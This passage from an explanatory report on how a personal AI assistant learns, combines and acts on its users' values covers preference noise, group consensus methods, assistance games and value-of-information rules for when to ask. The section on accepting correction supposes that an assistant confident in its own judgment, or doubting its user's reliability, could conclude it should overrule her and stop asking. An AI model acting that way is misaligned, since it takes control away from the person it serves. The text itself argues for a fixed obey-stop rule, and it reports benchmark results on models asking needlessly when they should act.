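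Economists tried to eliminate these reversals with higher stakes and clearer instructions, but failed. The reversals disappeared only in markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. So if the assistant asks Leila which hotel site she prefers, and later asks how many euros her privacy is worth, her two answers could imply opposite rankings, and neither ranking is necessarily the true one.

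Some constructed preferences also fade quickly. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that preferences that shifted while people were making a decision had returned to their starting point within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. An answer Leila gives while comparing hotels may be a poor guide to what she will want next month.

| Explanation | What the assistant would see | What it should do |
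|---|---|---|
| Noise | Answers go back and forth, however it words the question | Allow for reversed answers in its calculations and rely on her usual one |
| A real change of mind | One lasting switch, which also shows up in related choices | Give the older answers less weight or drop them |
| A preference constructed on the spot | The answer depends on the wording, or shifts during a decision and then fades | Ask in the form the real decision will take, and don't apply the answer elsewhere |
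| No settled view | She hesitates, and says "about equal" if she can | Record that she has no view instead of forcing a choice |

A stability score alone can't distinguish noise from a change of mind, because it doesn't depend on the order of the answers. If Leila picks X four times and then Y four times, her stability is 50%, the same as if she had alternated. But only two of the 70 possible orders of four Xs and four Ys have a single switch, so such a pattern is unlikely to arise by chance.

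In *Moral Change or Noise?*, the participants with the most stable answers came to rely more on their most important feature as the sessions went on. An AI system should ignore this change if they were tired, but follow it if practice had clarified what they cared about. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right. One could ask participants again when they are rested. If they start considering the neglected features again, fatigue was probably the cause.

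The assistant can also ask Leila why her answer changed, but people are good at inventing reasons for choices they never made. A reason is more convincing if it predicts something new. If she says a data leak at a hotel chain changed her mind, she should also be warier of other companies that store her passport details.

When she seems to have no view, discounting one option can show whether she is indifferent or torn. If €2 off settles the matter, she was close to indifferent and the assistant can take the cheaper option. If she is still torn at €20 off, the options probably involve values she can't easily trade, and the assistant should leave the decision to her. Even when someone is indifferent, the choice can harm others. Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone may not mind which patient gets a kidney, even though it matters to the patients. Similarly, Leila may not care which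 day the new sofa arrives, but the day may matter to Tomas, who has to stay home for it.

### When to stop and when to start again

Liscio and colleagues distinguish verifying a system that infers values (checking that it works as intended) from validating it (checking that its users are satisfied). They say it is still an unsolved problem to decide when the results are good enough to use. They compare this to deciding when interview research has reached saturation, the point at which further interviews add little, and suggest considering people's approval, the effort required of them and whether the results have levelled off.

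Elicitation has probably failed if:

- Leila contradicts herself on easy questions as well as on close calls
- rewording a question regularly reverses her answer
- the model predicts her later choices no better than a model of the average customer does
- she approves a summary that contains a deliberate error
- the assistant's confident predictions about real purchases keep turning out wrong.

It can probably stop for now if:

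- her answers to repeated questions agree across different days
- the model predicts her later choices about as well as her own stability allows
- new answers no longer change what the assistant would buy or book
- the only questions still open are ones on which she says she doesn't mind, and nobody else is affected.

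## Combining the values of several people

Leila's assistant works for her, but some of its decisions aren't hers alone to make. Tomas and Nora share the shopping account with her, and a shop that gets the family's address learns where all three of them live. At work, Leila's team might let the assistant choose a booking tool that everyone will have to use. Decisions can also affect people who have no part in making them. For example, a doorbell camera may film the neighbours' door, and a late message may interrupt Piet's evening.

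*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that decide for one person while taking other people's values into account from methods that combine several people's values into a value system for the group. Leila decides whether to message Piet, so the assistant only has to count his annoyance as a reason against it. The shopping account belongs to the whole family, so the assistant needs a way of choosing that all three members can accept.

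### One set of weights for three people

Suppose the assistant has estimated how much each of them cares about privacy relative to cost when they shop. Leila gives privacy a weight of 0.9, Tomas 0.2 and Nora 0.3. Assume for now that all three take privacy to mean how few companies get the family's address.

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, look for the value system that is closest to everyone's. They measure closeness with an ℓp distance, which depends on a number p that someone has to choose. Here the assistant would look for the shared weight x that minimises

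(|x − 0.9|^p + |x − 0.2|^p + |x − 0.3|^p)^(1/p)

Each term is the gap between the shared weight and one person's own weight. The higher p is, the more the large gaps count. When p is infinite, only the largest gap matters.

| p | Shared weight on privacy | How to find it | Gap for Leila, Tomas, Nora | Where the assistant buys Nora's running shoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | The middle answer (median) | 0.6, 0.1, 0 | Online marketplace |
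| 2 | 0.47 | The average | 0.43, 0.27, 0.17 | Brand's own shop |
| ∞ | 0.55 | Halfway between the two extremes | 0.35, 0.35, 0.25 | Brand's own shop |

The last column uses the three sellers from the earlier example, where the brand's shop wins if the weight on privacy is between 0.4 and 0.6.

Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian, because it follows the majority, and p = ∞ egalitarian, because it protects the person the consensus serves worst. "Utilitarian" is a little misleading, because p = 1 minimises disagreement about the weights rather than disappointment with the purchase. If each family member scores the sellers by their own weights, the totals are 1.6 for the marketplace, 1.8 for the brand's shop and 1.4 for the local shop. The brand's shop therefore gives the family the most total satisfaction, but p = 1 picks the marketplace. When people judge options by weighted sums,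 the average weight (p = 2) always picks the option with the highest total.

The method can also give some people more influence than others. If Leila counted three times as much as each of the others, because the assistant works for her, the shared weight would be 0.9 for p = 1 and 0.64 for p = 2. It would still be 0.55 for p = ∞, because the formula then depends only on the largest gap, not on anyone's influence.

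Lera-Leri and colleagues tried the method on survey data from 34 European countries, treating each country as one member of the group. They compared the weight on religiosity with the weight on permissiveness, and meant the result only as an illustration. When every country had equal influence, the weight on religiosity was 0.504 for p = 1 and 0.58 for p = ∞. When influence depended on population, it fell to 0.444 for p = 1, below the weight on permissiveness, but stayed at 0.58 for p = ∞. It stayed the same because 0.58 is halfway between the highest weight, Georgia's 0.94, and the lowest, the Czech Republic's 0.22, and the other 32 countries' weights don't affect it as long as they lie between those two.

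With many people, both extremes can give useless answers. In *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024) combined the value systems of 795 residents from the Dutch energy consultation described earlier. With p = ∞, all five values tied. With p = 1, the consensus linked no value to any policy, because no link had majority support. The most common link, between leadership and having the municipality take the lead, came from 45.2% of participants. With p = 2, the consensus kept the percentage of participants behind each link, and ranked cost-effectiveness first and nature second.

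Someone therefore has to choose p to suit the situation. In *Finding our common moral values*, Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025) recommend p = 1 when people's views are fairly similar, and a high p when a minority would otherwise always lose. In their example, a city's residents vote on how to spend part of its budget. Replacing stairs with ramps matters a great deal to a few people and hardly at all to the rest, so it may never win enough votes.

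### Exaggerating to get a better deal

Suppose Leila guesses that the assistant will look for a compromise, so she reports a weight of 1.0 instead of 0.9. The shared weight stays at 0.3 for p = 1, but rises to 0.5 for p = 2 and to 0.6 for p = ∞. At 0.6, her favourite, the local shop, ties with the brand's shop.

With p = 1, Leila can't gain by lying. Any answer above 0.3 leaves Nora's in the middle, and any answer below 0.3 moves the result further from what Leila wants. The drawback is that her sincere 0.9 has no more effect than an insincere 1.0 or a mild 0.4.

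The danger of exaggeration also depends on the size of the group. Among 100 people, an exaggeration of 0.1 would move the average by only 0.001, but it would still move the p = ∞ result by 0.05 if the person exaggerating already held the most extreme view. Liscio and colleagues warn that a single false report can significantly change an egalitarian consensus. Tomas can exaggerate too. If he says 0 and Leila says 1.0, the result is 0.5, the midpoint of the scale, whatever the family's real views are.

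The assistant can make exaggeration more expensive by estimating weights from what people buy with their own money. Leila would then have to keep paying the local shop's prices to appear to care more about privacy than she does.

### Groups instead of one consensus

A compromise can be good even though it matches nobody's values. In the shoe example, the brand's shop is nobody's first choice, but it is everyone's second choice and scores 0.6 by each person's own weights. Liscio and colleagues object generally to a single consensus because it may not represent any individual when people fall into distinct camps, but that objection is weak in this example.

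The objection is much stronger when people mean different things by the same word. Abia and colleagues imagine two people who both rank security first, but one wants citizens to carry guns and the other wants strict gun control. A consensus would also rank security first, but with an averaged meaning that neither accepts. The same would happen if the assistant averaged Leila's idea of privacy with Nora's. Abia and colleagues suggest splitting such a value in two, or leaving it out of the consensus when people's interpretations are too far apart.

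Another answer is to group people with similar priorities and give each group its own value system. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* tested this on 388 train travellers in Switzerland. Each had made nine choices between two routes, which differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and time between trains. As in the firefighter and driving simulations described earlier, the program learned one grounding for each value, shared by all groups, and separate weights for each group. The values here were speed, economy and comfort.

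A single value system matched 80.7% of a traveller's choices on average. It put nearly all its weight on comfort. Three groups raised the figure to 84.5%:

| Main priority | Average number of travellers | Choices matched | What stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 86.5% | Fewer business trips |
| Speed | 88 | 79.7% | 23% were on business, compared with 9% overall |
| Low cost | 38 | 81.6% | 16% were shopping, compared with 8% overall, and incomes were lower |

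The program didn't know the purpose of anyone's trip, so these patterns are some evidence that the groups are real. But the groups may partly be groups of trips rather than people. Leila might belong with the fast travellers on Monday and the thrifty ones on Saturday. An assistant that permanently assigned her to one group would then be wrong on the other day.

The gain of 3.8 percentage points is also modest, and differences between people may not have been the main problem. When the researchers fitted one neural network to everyone's choices, without requiring its scores to correspond to the three values, it matched over 96% of the choices. Some of that accuracy may be memorisation, but the result suggests that a weighted sum of three values missed a lot that the travellers had in common.

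In the firefighter and driving simulations, the program from Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also learned how an agent should behave on behalf of each group. The firefighters had five value systems, and the program found four or five groups. The drivers had 14 value systems, and the program sorted the drivers into four to six groups. For the firefighters, fewer than half of the groups' learned behaviours were optimal, though most came close.

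### Agreements that people can refuse

In these methods, a central program assigns everyone to a group. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues instead let people's agents form groups among themselves, and each person sets a limit on how far she will concede. It works like this:

1. Each agent starts with its own person's groundings and weights.
2. It links to other agents whose positions are within both people's limits.
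3. It moves a little towards the positions of the agents it is linked to, while its own person's views pull it back.
4. It drops links to agents that are now too far away, adds any that have come within range, and returns to step 3.

The agents that remain linked end up with the same value system. If nobody in Leila's family would link to someone whose weight on privacy differed by more than 0.2, Tomas and Nora would form a group and Leila would be on her own.

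The pull in step 3 is stronger for values a person cares about more. For each value, the method divides the gap between the shared weight and the person's own weight by 1 minus the person's own weight, then squares the result to get a penalty. A shared weight 0.1 away from the person's own therefore gives a total penalty of about 1.01 for Leila, but only 0.27 for Tomas and 0.13 for Nora. Tomas and Nora would agree on about 0.23, closer to Tomas's weight than to Nora's.

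This rule takes strong feelings into account, but it also rewards exaggeration. If all three set limits wide enough to form one group, they would settle on a privacy weight of about 0.71, far above any of the ℓp results. If Leila then claimed a weight of 0.95 instead of her true 0.9, the agreed weight would rise to about 0.89, almost exactly what she wanted.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues applied the method to 876 participants in the Dutch energy consultation. The number of groups depended on the limits:

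| Limit on conceding | Groups | Average distance between members' weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tight (a quarter of all pairs of people are closer than this) | 45 | not given here |
| Medium (half of all pairs) | 8 | 0.08 |
| Loose (three quarters of all pairs) | 3 | 0.12 |
| None | 1 | 0.25 |

With the tight limit, most people joined one large group and many of the rest were alone. The eight groups disagreed sharply about policy, which a single consensus would have hidden. One group's first choice was to make the municipality a sustainable energy provider for the whole country, an option another group ranked last.

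Smaller groups also left fewer people far from the value system they had supposedly agreed to than either ℓp extreme did. This is almost inevitable, because splitting people into more groups tends to bring each group's values closer to those of its members, and a group of one matches its only member exactly. The researchers gave everyone the same limits instead of letting participants choose their own, so the study doesn't show how much real people would concede or whether they would feel better represented.

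### Who decides when the action is shared

Separate groups work well for train travel because each passenger can take a different route. The municipality, however, may have eight groups but still need one energy policy. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that it could adopt different policies in different areas, but this would help only if people who agree live near each other.

The family has the same problem. The assistant could use Tomas's weights for his orders and Leila's for hers, but when Tomas buys from the marketplace, ten companies get Leila's home address. Knowing that Tomas and Leila belong to different groups doesn't settle whose values should apply to sharing that address.

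One could combine the groups' value systems with the ℓp method, but somebody would have to choose p again and decide whether a large group counts for more than a small one. Liscio and colleagues note that people may disagree about the principle as well as about the values. *A General Approach for Computing a Consensus* (2024) combines several values of p, with a correction that keeps p = 1 from dominating the result. Giving every principle a balanced share is also a disputable choice, so whatever the formula, a person or a procedure must still have the authority to decide.

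That authority shouldn't simply go to whoever runs the software. Liscio and colleagues argue that people must consent to having their values inferred and be able to challenge the outcome. Leila's assistant works for her, so Tomas could reasonably suspect it of choosing whichever p suits her. It would help if the family agreed on the rule before knowing which purchases it would affect, and if Tomas and Nora could see and correct the weights the assistant had given them.

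Abia and colleagues compare formulas with deliberation, in which people talk and work towards a compromise they accept voluntarily. Deliberation is slow, the same people may reach a different result on another day, and a dominant speaker or pressure to agree can distort it. These drawbacks are serious for a city, but with three people who eat dinner together, the assistant would usually do better to show them the three sellers and what each person would give up with each one. It should make sure that Nora, who doesn't pay the bills, has a real say. They might find another option, such as having Tomas's marketplace orders sent to a parcel locker, so that he gets his discount and no new company learns where they live.

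## Deciding when to act and when to ask

Even a careful assistant has to act on estimates that might be wrong. Suppose Leila needs a hotel room in Lisbon. She once chose the more private of two booking sites, so the assistant is 83% sure that she puts privacy ahead of cost. Whether that is sure enough to book without asking depends on how much harm a wrong booking would do and how much trouble asking her would be.

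### Learning first or learning while acting

One design separates learning from acting. The assistant learns Leila's values from a questionnaire or from her past choices, then treats them as settled while it books and buys. A developer can test what the assistant has learned before it spends any money, and Leila can answer all the questions in one sitting. But as *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) points out, the agent doesn't choose its questions based on what it will need to know when it acts. Leila might answer ten questions about beach resorts and none about airport hotels.

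In the other design, the assistant keeps track of its uncertainty and goes on learning while it works. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the human's preferences, but only the human knows those preferences at the start. The robot assigns a probability to each possible set of preferences and updates these probabilities after everything the human does. Because they share the reward, the human benefits from teaching and the robot from learning, so the designer doesn't have to add either as a separate goal. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game.

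In one example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person goes first and can make two items. The robot then works alone and can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would conclude that she prefers paperclips, probably by a fair margin, and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, her two items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot learns that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

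Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting this way is generally not the best strategy in such a game, and they warn designers to expect users to act differently. If Leila knows that the assistant is watching, she may pay €40 extra once to show it that she cares about privacy. An assistant that assumed she was choosing as if unobserved would overestimate how much privacy is worth to her.

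*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) compares the two designs directly. An agent that learns while acting can limit its questions to those that matter for its current task, and can do useful work before it has the answers. For example, a robot that doesn't know which pie filling someone wants can make the crust first. Similarly, the assistant could reserve a room tonight, with free cancellation, and ask Leila about the booking sites at breakfast.

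Assistance games are hard to use in practice. Chan, who worked on them as a student, writes in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* that they were too hard to apply directly to large models. By 2022, AI developers usually trained a reward model on people's preferences and then trained the AI system to score well on that model, which is closer to learning preferences first and acting on them afterwards. *AssistanceZero* (2025) has since trained an assistant for building houses in Minecraft, and in a study with real players it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give the first algorithms that provably learn efficiently when the human and the assistant play repeatedly, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. But a household is much more complicated than Minecraft, and for now a personal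 assistant is more likely to combine a model trained in advance with a separate rule for deciding when to ask.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much better the assistant's decision is expected to be if it learns an answer before acting. Suppose booking on the private site gains 10 points if Leila puts privacy first, and not booking the room gains 0. If she doesn't put privacy first, the booking loses 10 points when she can cancel it for a small fee, but 100 when it is non-refundable.

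| | Being wrong costs 10 | Being wrong costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Book without asking | 0.83 × 10 − 0.17 × 10 = 6.6 | 0.83 × 10 − 0.17 × 100 = −8.7 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then book only if the guess was right | 0.83 × 10 = 8.3 | 0.83 × 10 = 8.3 |
| Value of a perfect answer | 8.3 − 6.6 = 1.7 | 8.3 − 0 = 8.3 |

If interrupting Leila carries a 3-point penalty, the assistant should book the refundable room without asking, but ask before booking the non-refundable one. It is 83% confident in both cases, and a perfect answer would provide the same expected information gain, about two thirds of a bit, so the decisions differ only because a mistaken non-refundable booking would lose more points.

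In this example, the value of a perfect answer is either the expected loss from acting (the probability of being wrong times its cost) or the expected gain (the probability of being right times its benefit), whichever is smaller. With an interruption cost of 3, the assistant should ask about the refundable room when its confidence is between 30% and 70%, and about the non-refundable one when it is between 30% and 97%. Above those ranges it should book, and below them it should wait, because even a perfect answer wouldn't be worth the interruption.

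Whether asking is worthwhile also depends on what else the assistant could do with the answer. If it could switch to the cheaper site and gain 10 points there, a perfect answer about the refundable room would be worth 10 − 6.6 = 3.4 points, enough to justify asking.

Leila's answers aren't perfect either. If 15% of them are the opposite of what she would normally say, the value of an answer about the refundable room falls from 1.7 points to 0.2. For the non-refundable room, it falls from 8.3 to 4.5, which is still enough to justify interrupting her.

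### When uncertainty makes an agent accept correction

The same calculation gives an uncertain assistant a reason to let Leila stop it. Suppose it shows her each non-refundable booking for a moment before paying, and she cancels the ones she doesn't want. If she makes no mistakes, the assistant can expect 8.3 points instead of −8.7. An assistant that only wanted to serve her would have no reason to hide the cancel button. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* notes that an agent acting alone has to be more cautious than one that gives advice, since it can't rely on the person to prevent its mistakes.

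This reason to ask weakens as the assistant becomes more confident, even if its confidence is mistaken. For example, if Leila chose private sites three times only because they offered free cancellation, an assistant that considered just privacy and cost would be 99% sure that she puts privacy first. It would then value her answer at less than 1 point, even for the non-refundable room, and stop asking. More data of the same kind would make it more certain.

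The assistant also has less reason to let Leila decide if it thinks she makes mistakes. Suppose she cancels good bookings and approves bad ones at the same rate. For the refundable room, the assistant expects 6.6 points if it ignores her, so letting her decide is better only if her error rate is below 17%. People in the kidney studies reversed some of their answers about that often, so an assistant could plausibly conclude that it should overrule her. For the non-refundable room, letting her decide is better than not booking as long as her error rate is below about 33%.

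Sometimes people don't yet know what they want. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study a robot that helps someone who is learning her preferences by trying things. They found that a robot that assumes she already knows her preferences can be worse than no help. If Leila tries a hotel with no reception desk and the assistant treats that as a settled preference, it may keep booking such hotels before she has decided whether she likes them.

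The assistant should therefore obey an instruction to stop whether or not it calculates that obeying is worthwhile. A designer can make this a fixed rule and use value of information only to decide when the assistant should ask. The assistant would sometimes obey a mistaken instruction, but Leila could be sure it would stop even when it was confidently wrong.

### Testing the rule with language models

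Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned this calculation into a procedure for language models:

1. The model gives a probability to each thing the user might want.
2. For each candidate question, it predicts how likely each answer is.
3. It estimates its new probabilities after each answer, and how good its best action would then be.
4. It averages over the answers, then subtracts the value of acting now and the cost of asking.
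5. It asks the question with the highest result, or acts if no result is above zero.

They tested it with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, choosing a flight and shopping online. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess. In the flight task, they gave the model five of a user's earlier choices, and it had to predict which of three new flights she would want. In the shopping task, they removed details such as size and colour from the requests.

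The alternatives were never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, leaving it to the model to decide when it felt ready, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. The value-of-information rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The two exceptions were in the combined animal and disease task with Gemini, when questions were expensive:

| Cost of a question | Best alternative | Its score | Value-of-information rule |
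|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Always ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

The comparison was demanding because the researchers tried nine settings and reported the best alternative at each cost. A developer wouldn't know the best setting in advance, and it changed as the cost of asking rose. But the rule did worst where limiting questions mattered most. At a cost of 0.20, it would have scored higher by asking nothing, possibly because the model overestimated how much its questions would help. The model's probabilities were fairly accurate for animals but less so for diseases.

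The researchers also chose the penalty for asking a question and kept it the same for every question. But a question bothers Leila little while she has her phone in her hand and much more during dinner, and a fifth question is probably more annoying than the first. Repeated requests can also change how carefully she answers, which a fixed penalty doesn't capture.

### Asking the user or checking the world

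Sometimes the assistant can find the missing information without asking Leila. If she asks for "a later flight", only she knows whether she means later that day or later that week, but the assistant can look up her ticket number and the fare rules.

*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 19,022 steps from simulated customer-service tasks. In 89.1% of the cases where information was missing, the agent needed a fact it could check, such as a company's policy or the state of an order. In the other 10.9%, it needed to know what the user wanted. The shares would probably differ for a personal assistant, which has fewer databases and more varied requests, but an agent that asks its user whenever it is unsure will often ask about things it could check itself.

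The PROUR system proposes five interpretations of the user's goal and estimates what the agent should do next under each. If the interpretations lead to different actions, the agent asks the user. If it would still be unsure what to do under a given interpretation, it checks the facts. Otherwise, it acts.

Suppose Leila's request for "a later flight" has two equally likely interpretations. If one clearly calls for searching this evening's flights and the other for searching Friday's, the assistant has 1 bit of uncertainty about what to do, all because it doesn't know which she meant, so it should ask her. If it would be evenly split between changing the ticket and buying a new one under either interpretation, it again has 1 bit of uncertainty, but asking what she meant wouldn't help. It needs to check the airline's change fee instead.

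The researchers tested this on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, with Qwen3-8B, a small model, as the agent and a language model playing the user:

| Method | Average success | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 17.40% | 28.90 |
| PROUR, asking the user only | 25.15% | 23.20 |
| PROUR, checking facts only | 22.85% | 30.70 |
| PROUR, both | 28.17% | 21.33 |

Only asking the user helped more on average than only checking facts, even though far more of the missing information was about facts. This suggests that misunderstanding the goal can ruin a task that the agent otherwise carries out well. On the airline tasks, however, only checking facts did slightly better than the full system (30.00% compared with 29.33%), though with 50 tasks the difference is too small to mean much.

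The success rate of a stronger agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also rose, from 37.12% to 48.20%. Most of that gain didn't require training the question writer, since an untrained one raised the rate to 46.90%. Success peaked when the system could reassess its uncertainty 16 times per task and fell slightly when it could do so more often.

An agent also needs to ask useful questions, and asking many that sound sensible doesn't necessarily help. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to ask questions that made the user's true goal easier to predict. It asked 1.3 questions per task, and average success rose from 15.4% to 17.8%. Without training, the same model asked 4.2 questions per task, and success fell to 14.9%. Training it instead to ask questions that another model judged to be good lowered success to 13.2%.

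### When no answer would change the action

By the value-of-information rule, the assistant gains nothing by asking Leila a question if the same action is best whatever she answers. Suppose it doesn't know whether she prefers a balcony or a quiet street, but one room in her price range has both and is better than all the others. It should book that room without asking.

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current models can tell when to act, when to ask and when to propose changing the requirements. The tasks were sharing out objects, scheduling a meeting, choosing an apartment and matching people into stable pairs. The model had to act if one action was acceptable under every remaining possibility. If each possibility had an acceptable action but no action was acceptable under all of them, the model had to ask the question that would determine which action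 to take. If no action met the requirements, it had to propose the smallest permitted change to them.

The 4,320 tasks came in pairs, and both tasks in a pair involved the same kind of uncertainty. The model should act in one and ask or propose a change in the other. A model that asked whenever something was missing would get one task in each pair wrong.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5 were better at noticing that information was missing than at recognizing when it didn't matter. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.57% of tasks, but got both tasks right in only 85.56% of pairs. Of its 321 errors, 303 were in tasks where it should have acted. It failed about 14% of the tasks that called for action, but less than 1% of those that called for a question or a change. Claude Sonnet 5 made 468 of its 551 errors in tasks where it should have acted.

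Clearer instructions reduced the problem. On half of the tasks, the researchers first specified exactly what an answer should contain, then also asked the models to show their evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference. The share of pairs with two correct decisions rose as follows:

| Model | Original prompt | Specified answer | Specified answer and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
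| GPT-6 Astra | 85.74% | 89.17% | 95.19% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.07% | 81.67% | 88.70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.35% | 91.57% | 93.98% |

An assistant could likewise write down what it would do after each possible answer before interrupting Leila, and ask only if those actions differ. Reminding the models that they could ask or propose changes had little further effect.

The benchmark doesn't weigh the benefit of asking against the burden of interrupting. It treats a question as necessary whenever no single action is acceptable under every possibility, even if one possibility is very unlikely or the mistake would be trivial. By that standard, the assistant should ask about the refundable hotel room, although the answer gains only 1.7 points and the interruption loses 3. The benchmark is best suited to finding questions that are certainly pointless, while value of information also rules out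 questions whose answers would help less than the interruption would hurt.

An agent should sometimes treat being unable to meet a request differently from being unsure what the person wants. If Leila wants a room near her meeting for under €100 on a site that doesn't require her phone number, there may be no such room. The assistant could ask which requirement matters most to her, but it would be more useful to tell her that a suitable room costs €112 and ask whether it may spend the extra €12. It shouldn't give the site her number without asking her, just to stay within the budget.

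### Norms in the calculation

Norms complicate the decision because breaking one affects other people, and the assistant may not be sure the norm exists. In the earlier library example, the assistant was 71% sure that the reading room banned phone calls. Suppose taking a call there does 10 points of harm if there is a ban, including the annoyance to everyone else. A friend's call is worth 4 points to Leila, while a call from Nora's school about an accident is worth 50.

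| How the assistant treats the norm | Friend's call | School's call |
|---|---|---|
| As a hard limit whenever a ban is likely | Hold | Hold |
| As a penalty of 0.71 × 10 = 7.1 points | Hold | Put through |
| As binding if its probability is at least 0.5 | Hold | Hold |
| As binding if its probability is at least 0.95 | Put through | Put through |

The penalty gives the best result here because it accounts for both how likely the norm is and how important the call is. The assistant can also use it to decide when to find out more. If the assistant knew whether there was a ban, it could put the friend's call through in the 29% of cases without one, for an average gain of about 1.2 points. That justifies a quick look at the library's website, but not an interruption, which would lose 3 points. The assistant has no reason to check for the school's call, since it would put that call through either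 way.

A penalty doesn't suit things that people refuse to trade, such as the privacy of Nora's messages. With a penalty of 100 points, the assistant would read them whenever it expected to gain 101, even if it was mistaken about the gain. With a hard limit, the assistant doesn't have to estimate the benefit. But it will sometimes refuse when breaking the rule would be justified, so Leila needs a way to make an exception herself.

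The assistant still has to decide when a hard limit applies. Leila's ban on sending her passport scan is certain because she stated it, but the assistant has to infer most office norms. If it treated every suspected norm as an absolute ban, it would soon be unable to do much for her. For minor norms with similar consequences, a workable shortcut is to follow a norm only if the probability that it exists is above a threshold. The threshold should be lower when a breach would do more harm, which makes it a rough version of the penalty.

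### Fixed thresholds and standing permissions

An assistant could instead ask whenever its confidence falls below a fixed threshold, without calculating the value of each answer. This rule is simple and easy for Leila to understand, but no single threshold gives the right decision for both hotel rooms. At 90%, the assistant would ask about both, wasting her time on the refundable one. At 80%, it would book both without asking, with an expected loss of 8.7 points on the non-refundable one.

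A fixed threshold works better when mistakes do about the same harm each time, as when the assistant files receipts or sorts photos. It also helps to separate uncertainty about the request from uncertainty about the next action. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had language models report separately how confident they were in their next action and how incomplete the user's request seemed. The agent asked a question when the reported incompleteness passed a fixed threshold. For example, an agent looking for "a shirt" may be uncertain because many shirts are similar or because the user didn't give a size, and only the missing size calls for a question.

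Matsnev tested this with five models on shopping and household tasks, half of them with details missing. The tests used the F1 score, which rewards asking when details are missing and penalises asking when they aren't. On the household tasks, the new method's average score was 73% higher than that of a single confidence rating and 36% higher than that of a method that also remembered earlier ratings. The new method scored highest with all five models on the shopping tasks and with four on the household tasks. It needs no extra training or repeated sampling of answers, so it uses much less computation than a full value-of-information calculation. But the score treats every missing detail alike, whether it could cost Leila €5 or €500.

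Value of information helps the assistant estimate whether it knows enough to act, but Leila must also have authorised the action. The assistant may be 99% sure what she would write to Piet and still not be entitled to send it in her name. With standing permissions, she might allow it to rebook cancelled trains for up to €50 extra, but require her approval for anything non-refundable or any message to a colleague. These rules work while she is asleep or on a plane, and she can check afterwards whether the assistant kept to them.

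The opposite policy is to require approval for every action that changes something, such as placing an order or making a booking. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested one such system, SABER. It succeeded in 20.87% of tasks, somewhat more than the agent alone, but took 34.43 steps instead of 28.90. This is limited evidence about how permissions would work for real people, because the test used simulated users and measured completed tasks, not the harm that approval prevented.

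Permissions also go out of date, and they don't cover every case. A €50 limit that suited Leila in January may be too high after she loses a client, and "rebook cancelled trains" doesn't cover what to do if the only replacement arrives after her meeting. The assistant could give each permission an expiry date and ask again when a case differs from those she had in mind.

These rules can work together if the assistant applies them in the right order:

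| Rule | Where it serves best | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | Serious harm, or benefits that are easy to misjudge | Emergencies and badly worded rules |
| Standing permission | Routine actions that need Leila's authority | New situations and changed circumstances |
| Value of information | Authorised actions with very different stakes | Wrong probabilities, costs or possibilities |
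| Confidence threshold | Many similar, low-cost decisions | Rare but expensive mistakes |

The assistant should first rule out any action that breaks a hard limit, then check whether it has permission for the remaining ones. If it doesn't, it has to ask, however confident it is. If it does, it can use value of information to decide whether a question is still worthwhile. Where the stakes are small and similar, it can use a confidence threshold instead.

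On the Thursday night Leila was choosing a flight, the €90 fare was due to expire at midnight and nobody had confirmed the meeting. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 90% chance that the meeting is still on, and that a flight will cost €160 in the morning. If she buys the ticket now, she has a 10% chance of wasting €90, an expected loss of €9. If she waits, she has a 90% chance of paying €70 more, an expected loss of €63. Compared with buying now, getting a reply from Piet first would save her €9 on average, which hardly justifies breaking her office's norm against late messages.

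The assistant should check the shared work calendar first, since that disturbs nobody. The Sunday departure is still worth mentioning to Leila, because she is already looking at the booking and might buy a different flight as a result.

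## How acting changes what people say and want

Leila chooses her words according to what she expects the assistant to do with them, and what it does may change what she wants. The methods described so far treat her words and wishes as fixed while the assistant learns them.

### Instructions and descriptions

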